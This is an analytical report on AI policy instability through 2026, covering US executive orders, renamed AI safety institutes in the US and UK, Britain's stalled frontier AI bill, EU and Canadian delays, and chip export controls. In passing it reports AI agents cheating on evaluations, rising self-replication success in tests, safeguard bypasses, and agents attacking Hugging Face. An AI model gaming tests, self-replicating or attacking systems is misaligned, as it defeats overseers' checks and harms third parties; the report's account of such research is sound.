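Twelve days after the cancelled ceremony, Trump signed an order that Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) found nearly identical to a leaked draft. In a change that mattered a good deal to the companies, the signed order lets the government have a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, down from 90 in the May draft. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, reports that some in the industry had pushed for 14 days. The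 final text also added the Commerce Secretary to the consultations.

The new review and Biden's reporting duty are similar enough to compare directly. The terms in the right-hand column come from the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

| | Biden's order, 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Dual-use models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, until Commerce set other criteria | Those whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold in classified tests |
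| What companies provide | Reports and test results | The model itself, for up to 30 days |
| Risks examined | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, influence operations, self-replication | Cyberattacks |
| Obligation | Compulsory | Voluntary |

Trump's version is better in two respects. A capability test can catch a dangerous model that needed little computing power to train, and officials with access to a model can run their own tests instead of relying on the company's. But a company can decline to take part, and the order expressly rules out using the review to create a licensing system. The 30 days also end when the model is released to other trusted partners, which may be well before its public release.

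On 12 June, ten days after signing the order, the administration showed that it could still compel a company when it directed Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The directive covered some of Anthropic's employees, DW reports. Anthropic then switched both models off for every customer, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The government also asked OpenAI to restrict its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

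The controls lasted eighteen days. The Commerce Department ended them on 30 June, as Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) records. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited an evaluation by the Bureau of Industry and Security of the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands, in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). The bureau, which had proposed quarterly reporting in 2024, was now using its power over exports.

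The episode bears on how voluntary the June review is. In The Next Web's reading, companies can refuse without penalty. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* suggests that taking part may be close to compulsory in practice, because a company that refuses risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. Anthropic's shutdown of two models for every customer gives other companies reason to agree with Mondaq, although nobody has shown that the directive punished a refusal to cooperate.

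### From Gold Eagle to the White House Accord

The June order also called for a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and decide which to repair first. The administration announced it on 14 July as Gold Eagle, run by the Treasury and the departments of Defense and Homeland Security. The White House (2026) reported that Gold Eagle had already begun collecting and ranking flaws. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) stresses that Gold Eagle is separate from the review of frontier models, which ran on its own 60-day timetable, so progress on one is not evidence of progress on the other.

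The order Trump revoked contained a forerunner of Gold Eagle. In that 2023 order, Biden told the departments of Defense and Homeland Security to run pilot projects using AI to find and fix flaws in government software. The idea returned on a larger scale as Gold Eagle once the problem had become urgent.

However, its legal foundations are weak. FDD argues that companies will hesitate to share what they find if doing so exposes them to lawsuits or antitrust claims, and that only Congress can give them adequate protection, as it did for other cyber threat information in 2015. The government also has too few specialists to judge which flaws matter most, and CISA, one of the agencies involved, has recently faced staff and budget cuts.

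Executive Order 14434, which Trump signed on 29 September, directs agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter finds in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order imposes no obligations on private companies and changes no statute. The only provision that might have consequences calls for a proposed legal definition of the new term by late November. If Congress adopted a definition broader or narrower than the current one, existing AI laws could cover different products.

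On the same day, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, to have an internal team check that the monitoring works, to hire an independent outside auditor, and to make a committee of independent board members responsible for getting problems fixed. Biden's order had not required outside audits or board committees. The accord has no enforcement mechanism of its own, but Arnold & Porter warn that regulators or private parties could sue a company for deceiving the public if it breaks its word. The signatories also said it "may make sense to codify these steps" later.

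Trump then announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Engadget's *Trump announces an AI czar for his newly created 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the force's first task is a study of AI's risks and opportunities, due within 120 days. The force draws its members from existing agencies and reports to the president and his chief of staff, so its influence depends on their interest in it.

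At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" or anything that would control and stifle AI. He also said "we have to watch it" and spoke of managing its bad elements (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). Since June he had favoured voluntary oversight and opposed binding rules, and the speech was consistent with that position, so it should not be counted as another reversal.

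### Elections or presidential discretion

This history supports two different explanations for why US policy on AI is unstable. The first is that elections hand power to people who want to undo their predecessors' work. The second is that the president can make and reverse policy alone, at any time during the term.

The events of January 2025 support the electoral account. Trump revoked Biden's order within hours of taking office. The provisions that disappeared were largely those the parties disagreed about, such as compulsory reporting and fairness checks, while the administrative structures remained. The most important loss was the Commerce Department's unfinished reporting rule, which the department would probably have completed had the Democrats kept the presidency.

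Events since May 2026 favour the other account. The same president, with the same party controlling Congress, cancelled a signing at the last minute, cut the review period by two-thirds, restricted two models and released them eighteen days later. Frazier and Rozenshtein's description of the May calls suggests that presidential discretion gives a great deal of influence to whoever can reach the president by phone. The June order remained in force after the midterms, as Jones Walker note.

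The timing of events in 2026 does not completely rule out electoral motives. Trump signed the accord five weeks before the midterms, when AI was on many voters' minds, and he may have wanted something to show them, though there is no direct evidence of this. The June order is harder to explain that way, since the appearance of Mythos explains both its timing and its narrow focus on cyberattacks.

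Presidential discretion looks like the more basic problem. An election could end the reporting duty in a day only because the duty depended on a president's signature. But the same discretion let Trump respond to Mythos without waiting for Congress. The policy he changed in June had left a serious risk largely unaddressed, so some of the instability between elections came from the government learning.

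A presidential AI policy could therefore be rewritten in any year, even if no change of party is in prospect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a president has a 15% chance each year of substantially rewriting his own policy. The policy then has a $0.85^4$, or 52%, chance of lasting a four-year term intact. A forecaster who counted only changes of party would have called it safe. The 15% includes changes that strengthen the policy as well as changes that weaken it. In 2026 the rewriting mostly added oversight, so forecasters have to estimate the chance that a policy will change separately from the chance that it will get weaker.

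## Telling a renamed safety institute from a weakened one

Trump's administration has renamed the US government's AI testing body twice, and the British government renamed its counterpart once, in February 2025. Both governments removed the word "safety" from the name. Staff at both bodies kept testing models afterwards, but by November 2026 the US body was in much worse shape than the British one, which no one could have told from their names.

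### A checklist for continuity

A safety institute does its job if it can find a dangerous capability in a model and report it to someone who can act. Seven things help to show whether it still can:

- Mandate: which risks and duties the new text includes, and which have gone.
- Staff: how many people can test models, and whether the senior ones stay.
- Budget: what the institute itself can spend. Governments often announce one large sum for several programmes.
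- Access to unreleased models: which companies provide them, whether testers can switch off the safeguards, and whether a company can refuse.
- Published evaluations: how many there are, how recent they are, and whose models they cover.
- Leadership tenure: how long each head lasts, and why they leave.
- Place in government: whom the head answers to, and who could stop a result from coming out.

Staff and access matter most, because an institute can't test models without them, whatever its mandate. Published evaluations are the easiest for an outsider to check, but a gap in publication can mislead, since testing may continue in private. New leaders and reporting lines don't necessarily reduce the amount of testing, but they do affect whether anyone outside the government should trust the results.

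### The US mandate from 2023 to 2026

The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute inside NIST in November 2023. According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, its original job was to assess AI risks, publish safety benchmarks and develop standards for transparency, robustness and reliability.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of censorship and regulation in the name of national security, and promised that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards". Under its new mandate, the centre would still test models for national security risks, but was to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as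 cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also took on commercial and diplomatic work, and was to compare American systems with those of adversaries, look for hidden backdoors in foreign models, and guard US companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad.

The most important omission is loss of human control, which Biden's 2023 order had named as a danger. The words "such as" allow the centre to study it, but "demonstrable" makes it harder to justify research on a danger that hasn't yet appeared outside a laboratory. The centre still did some relevant work. A NIST presentation (2026) describes the centre's published research on AI agents that cheat on evaluations to score higher, which makes tests less reliable for judging whether a model is under control.

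The second renaming, which followed Trump's September order on terminology, changed much less. By 30 September NIST had also retitled its main AI page *Super intelligence*. The mandate on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page is nearly word for word the one from June 2025, except that "SI" replaces "AI" and "NIST staff" replaces a named NIST laboratory. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* reports that the Pentagon renamed its own AI office in November, and that the Marine Corps told its personnel the new term covers the same technologies and leaves the rules on security and responsible use unchanged. Because the vocabulary changed across the whole government, the centre's new name is no evidence of whether the centre itself was weakened.

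### What the US centre could still do

CAISI's access to models improved for about a year after it lost "safety" from its name. The EA Crux Project's wiki page *US AI Safety Institute* dates its first formal agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, to August 2024. By July 2026 it was also working with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Financial Express. Companies waived their terms of service so that testers could try to break a model's safeguards, and CAISI announced in May 2026 that developers frequently supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. The newest agreements also allowed testing in classified settings. All the agreements were voluntary, and CAISI renegotiated the older ones to match Lutnick's instructions.

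The budget was $10 million for the 2026 financial year, the same as in each of the two years before, according to Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, a vendor's blog post and so a weak source. A flat budget is a cut in practice if prices rise and there are more companies and more capable models to test.

The centre's published work is mixed evidence on whether it has been weakened. NIST's list of its publications includes assessments of Chinese models from DeepSeek and Z.ai, as well as joint tests with the British institute. But the centre shares results with its American partners in confidence, so the public has seen only a small part of its evaluations.

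HeadTopics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, a news aggregator's summary from November 2026, reported that the centre had stopped releasing its regular safety assessments in August. That roughly fits NIST's list, where the latest model is Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released on 14 August. But the claim that the centre publishes nothing is overstated, because since the September renaming it has issued guidance on handling incidents during training and evaluation, as well as the draft evaluation guidance of November. The centre has apparently stopped publishing its own test results but still advises others on how to test.

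### Three heads in four months

The centre's leadership was unstable between April and July 2026. Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, was out within a week. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed him on realising that he had worked for Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration at the time. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, gives a milder version from her own sources, in which the Commerce Department picked someone else while Burns was still being onboarded. The accounts differ on how far he had got, but in both the administration chose a technical expert and dropped him almost at once, so the post evidently offered little protection from dismissal.

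His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's science office in Trump's first term. Fall resigned after three months, and the department gave no reason. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST and a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, then took over as acting director on top of his existing job. He was still acting director in November.

Meanwhile, the White House was becoming more involved in running the centre. In about April, well before the second renaming, Lutnick had invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, to help manage it. On 12 October the news site The Information reported, in an account carried by CNA, that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Former officials also said that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according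 to HeadTopics.

There is a reasonable case for the move. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department showed the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to decisions on AI. The centre had been losing influence. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reports that it did not take part in Gold Eagle, although the Commerce Department did. Critics fear that White House officials could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Nobody has publicly shown that this has happened, but outsiders have little chance of noticing while the centre releases no assessments.

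Lutnick renamed the institute in 2025, but most of the damage came in 2026. The centre had its most productive year after that first renaming, so the new name did not mark the point at which it failed. The law firm WilmerHale expects the new Congress to ask how the leadership and staffing changes have affected the centre's capacity and independence.

### The British institute

Conservative Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the UK's AI Safety Institute in November 2023, after meeting the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind earlier that year (The Star, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026). The institute has since worked under two Labour prime ministers, Keir Starmer and, from July 2026, Andy Burnham.

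Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in Munich. He said its scientists were "not looking into freedom of speech" or deciding what counts as bias (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). He kept chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and the possibility that AI could undermine human control in the institute's remit. Kyle didn't say how much research on bias had been under way, so it is hard to tell how much the institute gave up.

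The institute's later work shows that it did research human control of AI. Its first Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025, drew on two years of tests. Over that period, models' success rate in controlled settings on tasks needed for self-replication (copying themselves to other computers) rose from under 5% to over 60%, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. The institute added that models would probably still fail at this in the real world. It also studied political persuasion, so Kyle's exclusions did not end all research on AI's effects on society.

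The same report found that testers could find a general way around the safety rules of every system they tried, but that the time this took rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute published work on why models sometimes act against their users' intentions, and an evaluation of the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The government used its analysis of Mythos that month to warn business leaders, according to WiredGov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026). British readers could therefore see results on an American model that the US centre would normally share only in confidence.

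Funding has grown, but the government has not said how much of the new money the institute will get. The Budget of November 2026 put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defence, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the last spending review (10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*). A Cabinet Office spokesperson, quoted in AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, called the institute the best-funded of its kind in the world. The institute calls itself the largest government team in its field on the web page introducing its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Both claims come from interested parties, but HeadTopics also describes the institute's budget as far above its American counterpart's $10 million.

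### Testing by invitation

The institute still cannot make a company hand over a model. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the companies building the most powerful models. More than a year later the government had not introduced a bill, as LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) complained. In November 2026 Burnham was still asking companies to be transparent and offering them the institute's help with evaluation.

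A company that dislikes a result could therefore refuse access to its next model or offer less time with it. This gives the institute a reason to be tactful. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, the chair of a House of Commons committee asked ministers, in a letter published by UK Parliament, whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Stuart Harvey, a software executive quoted in ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, wants the government to make transparency a condition of operating in Britain.

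### The letter of 30 November 2026

On 30 November the institute published a letter briefing Burnham, at his request, on the growing risks. Its scientists wrote that they were "highly uncertain" but believed AI capabilities could, on the current course, outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. They saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. They also judged that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement, had come "a lot closer in recent months" (The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

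The institute had earlier found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months, ITPro reports. By February 2026, the doubling time had fallen to under five months, which raises the yearly growth in task length from a factor of about 2.8 to more than five.

Burnham read the letter's main conclusion to a parliamentary committee and announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. So an institute without "safety" in its name raised the central worry of AI safety research with the head of government, who made it public. The letter is weaker evidence that the institute is independent, because its conclusion supported Burnham's plan for an agreement among the G20 countries in 2027, and nobody knows whether he would have published a conclusion that embarrassed him.

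### The international network

The institutes also belong to an international network, which has dropped "safety" from its name too. The Biden administration hosted its first meeting, in San Francisco, when it was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. According to NIST, it has published a list of key practices and open questions on measuring AI systems under the new name. Shared methods are useful, but they do not replace a national institute's access to models. Burnham has separately offered the British institute's expertise to other countries and asked the institute to publish proposed international standards.

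### The two bodies side by side

| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Narrower since June 2025; almost the same text after the second renaming | No work on bias or free speech; weapons, cyberattacks and human control remain |
| Staff | Three senior officials reportedly due to move to the White House | By its own account, the largest government team in its field |
| Budget | About $10 million a year, flat since 2024 | Larger and apparently growing; exact share of new money unclear |
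| Access to models | More companies than in 2024; voluntary | Includes Mythos Preview; voluntary |
| Published evaluations | Mostly of Chinese models; reported halt since August 2026 | Continuing, including American models |
| Leadership | Three heads between April and July 2026, the third still acting in November | Same chief technology officer in December 2025 and May 2026 |
| Place in government | Inside NIST, under growing White House control | Inside the science department, with a direct line to the prime minister |
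| Judgement | Weakened in 2026 | Renamed and still effective |

The British institute has kept publishing its own results, while the US centre has no permanent head and its assessments have apparently stopped. Closeness to the country's leader does not explain this difference. Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, was also advising Starmer on AI in May 2026.

### Whether dropping "safety" was worth it

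The evidence that the change reduced safety research is strongest in the United States. A NIST presentation from March 2026 lists the centre's five focus areas: spreading AI through the US economy, helping American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, protecting American AI from adversaries, and supporting its secure deployment. Only secure deployment comes close to the centre's original purpose. With a flat budget, assigning evaluators to measure China's progress leaves fewer to look for dangers in American models.

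There is also evidence that the change protected the centre politically. MacKenzie, writing for an advocacy group in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw its core mission continuing under a new name with support from both parties. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, has called for making the centre a permanent part of NIST. The administration had revoked Biden's AI order, but it kept the institute set up under that order, maintained the institute's funding level and expanded its agreements with companies.

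Both effects are plausible, but the political benefit is harder to establish. The administration might have kept the AI Safety Institute under its old name anyway, because it needed people who could test models, especially after Mythos appeared. Any protection from the new name was also limited, since Burns still lost the job and the assessments stopped coming out.

Renaming the institute seems to have done little harm in Britain, because its research on weapons and human control continued. The change probably brought little political benefit either. A Conservative government had founded the institute and a Labour one already supported it when Kyle changed the name, so no government has yet wanted to close it.

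## Judging why AI laws are repeatedly delayed

The British institute still tests models by invitation because no bill giving it the right to test them has reached Parliament. Labour promised binding rules in its 2024 manifesto and has governed ever since, so the delay was not caused by a successor government opposed to the rules.

A late bill tends to have several plausible causes at once, so a delay is harder to explain than a repeal, which has a date and usually a signature. It helps to ask whether the supposed cause came before the delay and whether it also slowed other laws it should have affected.

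| Possible cause | What one would expect to see if it mattered |
|---|---|
| Election | Work stops around the vote, and the new majority drops or rewrites the bill |
| Change of leader | The bill stalls after the handover, although the same party governs |
| Pressure from abroad | The bill slips after a foreign government objects, while bills it doesn't care about proceed |
| Industry lobbying | The postponed duties are the ones companies asked to postpone |
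| Bundling with another dispute | Most of the argument is about the other half of the bill |
| Unfinished technical standards | Duties that depend on the missing standards wait, and other duties start on time |

### Britain's frontier bill up to May 2026

The election of July 2024 put the bill on the agenda. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government had preferred non-binding guidance and had no short-term plans to go further, as Deniston, Edwards and Bond note in *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*. In February 2024, Labour's Peter Kyle had said his party would require AI companies to share test data and to tell the government before building systems above a certain capability.

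Labour was vaguer about AI legislation in office than in its manifesto. In the King's Speech that July, which sets out a government's programme for the parliamentary session, ministers said only that they would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". They named no AI bill and gave no details in the briefing notes. Donald Trump had not yet been re-elected, so some of the hesitation predates any pressure from his administration.

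According to Jackson's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (2025), Kyle, by then technology secretary, said in November 2024 that he would legislate within a year. The planned short bill would have made compulsory a voluntary agreement from a year earlier, under which nine companies would let governments test their frontier models before release. In January 2025 the government told a select committee that it would "shortly" publish a consultation on binding rules, as SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025) records. The government also planned to give the testing institute a statutory basis.

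Trump took office on 20 January. In February, anonymous Labour sources told The Guardian that ministers would not publish the AI bill before the summer because they wanted to please his administration. That same month, Vice President J.D. Vance attacked Europe's "excessive regulation" at a summit in Paris. The timing fits US pressure well, but Prime Minister Keir Starmer had already released an AI plan in January that put innovation first and made little mention of safety. The government may have been losing interest in the bill before the US objected.

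Ministers then postponed the bill for at least another year and decided to replace it with a broader one covering copyright as well as safety. According to a Guardian report relayed by Tech Monitor, they dropped the short version because they wanted to stay aligned with the United States and feared deterring AI companies from expanding in Britain. Neither reason is direct evidence of lobbying, since a government can accommodate companies without being asked to.

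Adding copyright to the bill tied its safety rules to a largely unrelated dispute. The House of Lords was already fighting the government over a plan to let AI companies train on copyrighted work unless its owners opted out, and Elton John and Paul McCartney supported campaigns against the plan. To illustrate with invented numbers, if safety and copyright each had an independent 60% chance of being settled in time for a given session, a bill that needed both settled would have a 36% chance of being ready.

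Public opinion doesn't explain the delay. In a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, which Tech Monitor cites, 88% of people in Britain thought the government should be able to halt AI products that pose severe risks.

By December 2025 a minister was telling the Commons only that "those AI laws" should balance growth and safety and remain adaptable (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 left the bill out (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*). The programme did include a scheme for businesses to try out AI products under supervision, according to SCL's *King's Speech 2026* (2026).

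### A cyber bill from the same month

In July 2024 the government announced another technology law, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the NCSC, Britain's cyber security agency, welcomed as a landmark. Ministers set out its contents in April 2025 and presented it to Parliament on 12 November 2025, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). When the session ended in spring 2026, they carried the bill over into the next one. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that the department that proposed the bill no longer exists and that its successor tabled 64 amendments.

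Both bills had the same governing party, the same two prime ministers and the same crowded timetable, so these can't explain why only the cyber bill advanced. That leaves causes specific to frontier AI. One is American pressure, since the AI bill was aimed at a handful of mostly American companies. Another is that the AI bill was harder to draft. The cyber bill largely updates regulations from 2018 and has a recent EU law as a model, while the AI bill had almost nothing to build on. The comparison can't separate these two causes, but the reports of what ministers said in private point more to American pressure.

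Britain also depends on American goodwill for access to models. Liam Byrne, chair of the Business and Trade Committee, said at a hearing in July that the United States had delayed British access to some advanced models in recent weeks (*Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the US, and the British institute had resumed its tests by October. A British statute could compel a company to hand over a model, but it couldn't lift an American ban on sending the model abroad.

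### The change of prime minister

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026, two months after ministers left the bill out of the King's Speech, so the handover did not cause that omission, though it may have delayed the bill by a few more months. AI seemed a "largely peripheral" issue for him when he arrived, according to a Financial Times article quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* He later told MPs that he "had to be persuaded" to give the AI minister a seat in the Cabinet (LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules*).

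That minister, Kanishka Narayan, said at Labour's 2026 party conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). Ministers had previously used copyright as a reason to wait for a bigger bill, but Narayan was now using it to argue against having one at all. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was overstating the law. Developers who train on unlicensed work risk being sued by the owners, but developing a model is not banned. Narayan's argument also doesn't address models trained abroad. Getty Images dropped its claim that Stability AI had infringed copyright in training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

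On 12 October, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". A week later the government tabled an AI amendment to the cyber bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment is meant to help the government learn how AI security incidents happen, and that detailed rules and a consultation will follow.

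Commentators disagree about how much power the amendment gives. Smith (2026) argues in an opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, that ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and punish those that refuse to test their models. Miller's opinion piece, *Cyber security*, describes a narrower power to gather information after an organisation loses control of an AI agent. In the Commons, the Labour MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example of an incident the amendment would cover, and the minister said he might need to answer by letter.

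The amendment shows that bundling can also speed a measure up. Joining safety to copyright delayed it while a harder dispute was settled, whereas adding part of it to the cyber bill put that part into a law already close to passing. This also reduced scrutiny, since the clause arrived, as Smith points out, at the last substantive stage for amendments.

MPs from the governing party have kept asking for a proper bill. On 18 November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which has seven Labour members out of eleven, published *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The report found that Britain "does not have a legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance" and listed ten gaps, including no legal power to obtain models, no compulsory incident reporting and no power to halt a release. According to SCL, the Society for Computers and Law, the committee wants an AI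 Safety and Security Bill in the next session. The bill would create a regulator separate from the institute, with power to pause high-risk training and prohibit deployment.

Twelve days later Burnham announced the AI Cabinet Committee. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* commits the government to passing the cyber bill but does not mention a frontier AI bill. A Cabinet committee could settle disagreements between departments, as any bill covering both copyright and safety would require, but it can't place duties on a company. Talks on the "Manchester Compact", the G20 agreement he wants, could become another reason to wait, since the summit is not until November 2027. The select committee had already warned that seeking an international agreement must not delay safeguards at home.

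### The European Union's postponed duties

The EU has delayed part of its AI law. The AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties begin in stages. Many of them concern "high-risk" AI, which means AI used for sensitive purposes such as hiring, credit and policing, or in regulated products such as medical devices. These duties were due to start in August 2026 for sensitive purposes and August 2027 for products. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

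The rules for general-purpose models kept to their original timetable. Developers have had duties under them since August 2025, and the European Commission gained powers to enforce those duties in August 2026. These powers matter more for frontier safety than the postponed duties. The Commission can demand information, evaluate models and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

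The EU delayed its rules for high-risk AI but not those for general-purpose models, which helps to separate the possible causes of delay. In July 2025 dozens of European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on both. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to finish the technical standards for high-risk systems by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. Developers of general-purpose models, by contrast, had a code of practice to follow before their duties began. American pressure doesn't explain the difference well, because the rules that went ahead fall mostly on American companies.

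Unfinished standards are therefore a better explanation than lobbying for which duties were delayed, but they did not make the delay necessary. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the law, but the duties could have started without any standards. Lobbying may well have influenced how the Commission responded to the missing standards.

European voters elected a more right-wing Parliament in June 2024, which probably made the delay easier to pass. But the Commission publicly ruled out a pause in early July 2025 and then proposed the delay in November, under the same president and with no European election in between.

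### Canada's lost act

Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act was one of three acts in Bill C-27, which Justin Trudeau's Liberal government introduced in June 2022. The other two dealt with privacy. The AI act would have regulated "high-impact" systems but left the government to define them later. The responsible minister proposed extensive amendments in late 2023, and the committee examining the bill then got stuck on the privacy provisions, particularly a proposed tribunal.

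On 6 January 2025 Trudeau announced that he would resign, and the governor general prorogued Parliament at his request. This ended the session and all unfinished bills, including C-27. The Commons could have revived C-27 in a new session, but Trudeau's successor, Mark Carney, called an election the day before Parliament was due to return.

The Liberals won again in April. Carney appointed Canada's first AI minister, Evan Solomon, who said the country should put less emphasis on regulation and more on the economic benefits of AI. The government did not reintroduce the act when Parliament met in May, even though the same party had written it.

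Prorogation ended a bill that had already been in Parliament for two and a half years. Combining AI and privacy rules in one bill probably caused much of that delay, because the committee spent so long on privacy. A separate AI bill might have passed before the crisis, although its vagueness could also have delayed it.

### How much elections explain

Elections explain more in Canada than elsewhere. Trudeau resigned with an election due within months and his party far behind in the polls, and the early election removed the last chance of reviving the bill. Even in Canada, elections explain how the bill ended better than why it was still unfinished when Trudeau resigned.

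Elections explain little of the delay in the EU. Britain has not held a general election since the one that produced the promise of a bill, and the change of prime minister explains a few months of delay at most. The election that did most to delay the British bill was probably the American one of November 2024. A forecast based only on likely changes of party in Britain would have missed it, so forecasts for a country that relies on foreign AI companies should also include elections in those companies' home country.

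### Telling a live bill from a stalled one

The two British bills differ clearly on three signs that anyone can check.

| Sign | Cyber bill | Frontier AI bill |
|---|---|---|
| Published draft | Since November 2025 | None |
| Consultation | Policy statement in April 2025; consultation on the AI rules to follow | Promised "shortly" in January 2025, with no date |
| Parliamentary time | Carried over in 2026, with MPs debating it in November | Left out of the 2026 programme |

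A draft that only ministers have seen is weak evidence that a law is coming. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, once said the government was drafting a frontier AI bill, but nothing came of it. A published draft can be almost as weak if no parliamentary time has been set aside for it. In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, which the campaign group ControlAI had drafted, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). It is a private member's bill, and these rarely pass unless the government makes time for them.

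Parliamentary time is the best of the three signs, but Canada's proposed act had a published text and a committee working on it and still never became law. So it helps to check when a bill last moved forward and whether it can pass before the session ends. For a law already in force, like the EU's, the equivalent check is whether the technical standards will be ready before the duties begin.

British governments normally reply to select committees within two months, so ministers should respond to the call for an AI Safety and Security Bill by about mid-January 2027. A reply that gives a closing date for a consultation would be the first solid sign since 2024 that the government still plans to introduce the bill. If ministers promise only to legislate when necessary, the bill is probably still stalled.

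## Separating stable law from unstable decisions in US chip export controls

Training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips, most of them designed by the American company Nvidia, so export controls give the US government some influence over who can build one. The United States has had a law that covers exports of these chips since 2018, and it has remained in force through two changes of party in the White House. But since October 2022 the government has made eight major changes to the rules on who may buy the chips, five of them under one president.

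### What the 2018 Act settles

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president, acting mainly through the Commerce Department, control exports of goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. After an earlier act lapsed in 2001, presidents relied on emergency powers to keep the controls in force. The 2018 Act has no expiry date, so the power itself is durable.

The Act does not specify which chips need a licence or which countries may have them. Commerce can block or allow advanced chip exports without input from Congress, as The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* explains. An exporter has to check whether a chip exceeds a performance threshold and whether the rules cover its destination or buyer. If so, the exporter applies for a licence, and Commerce decides after consulting other departments.

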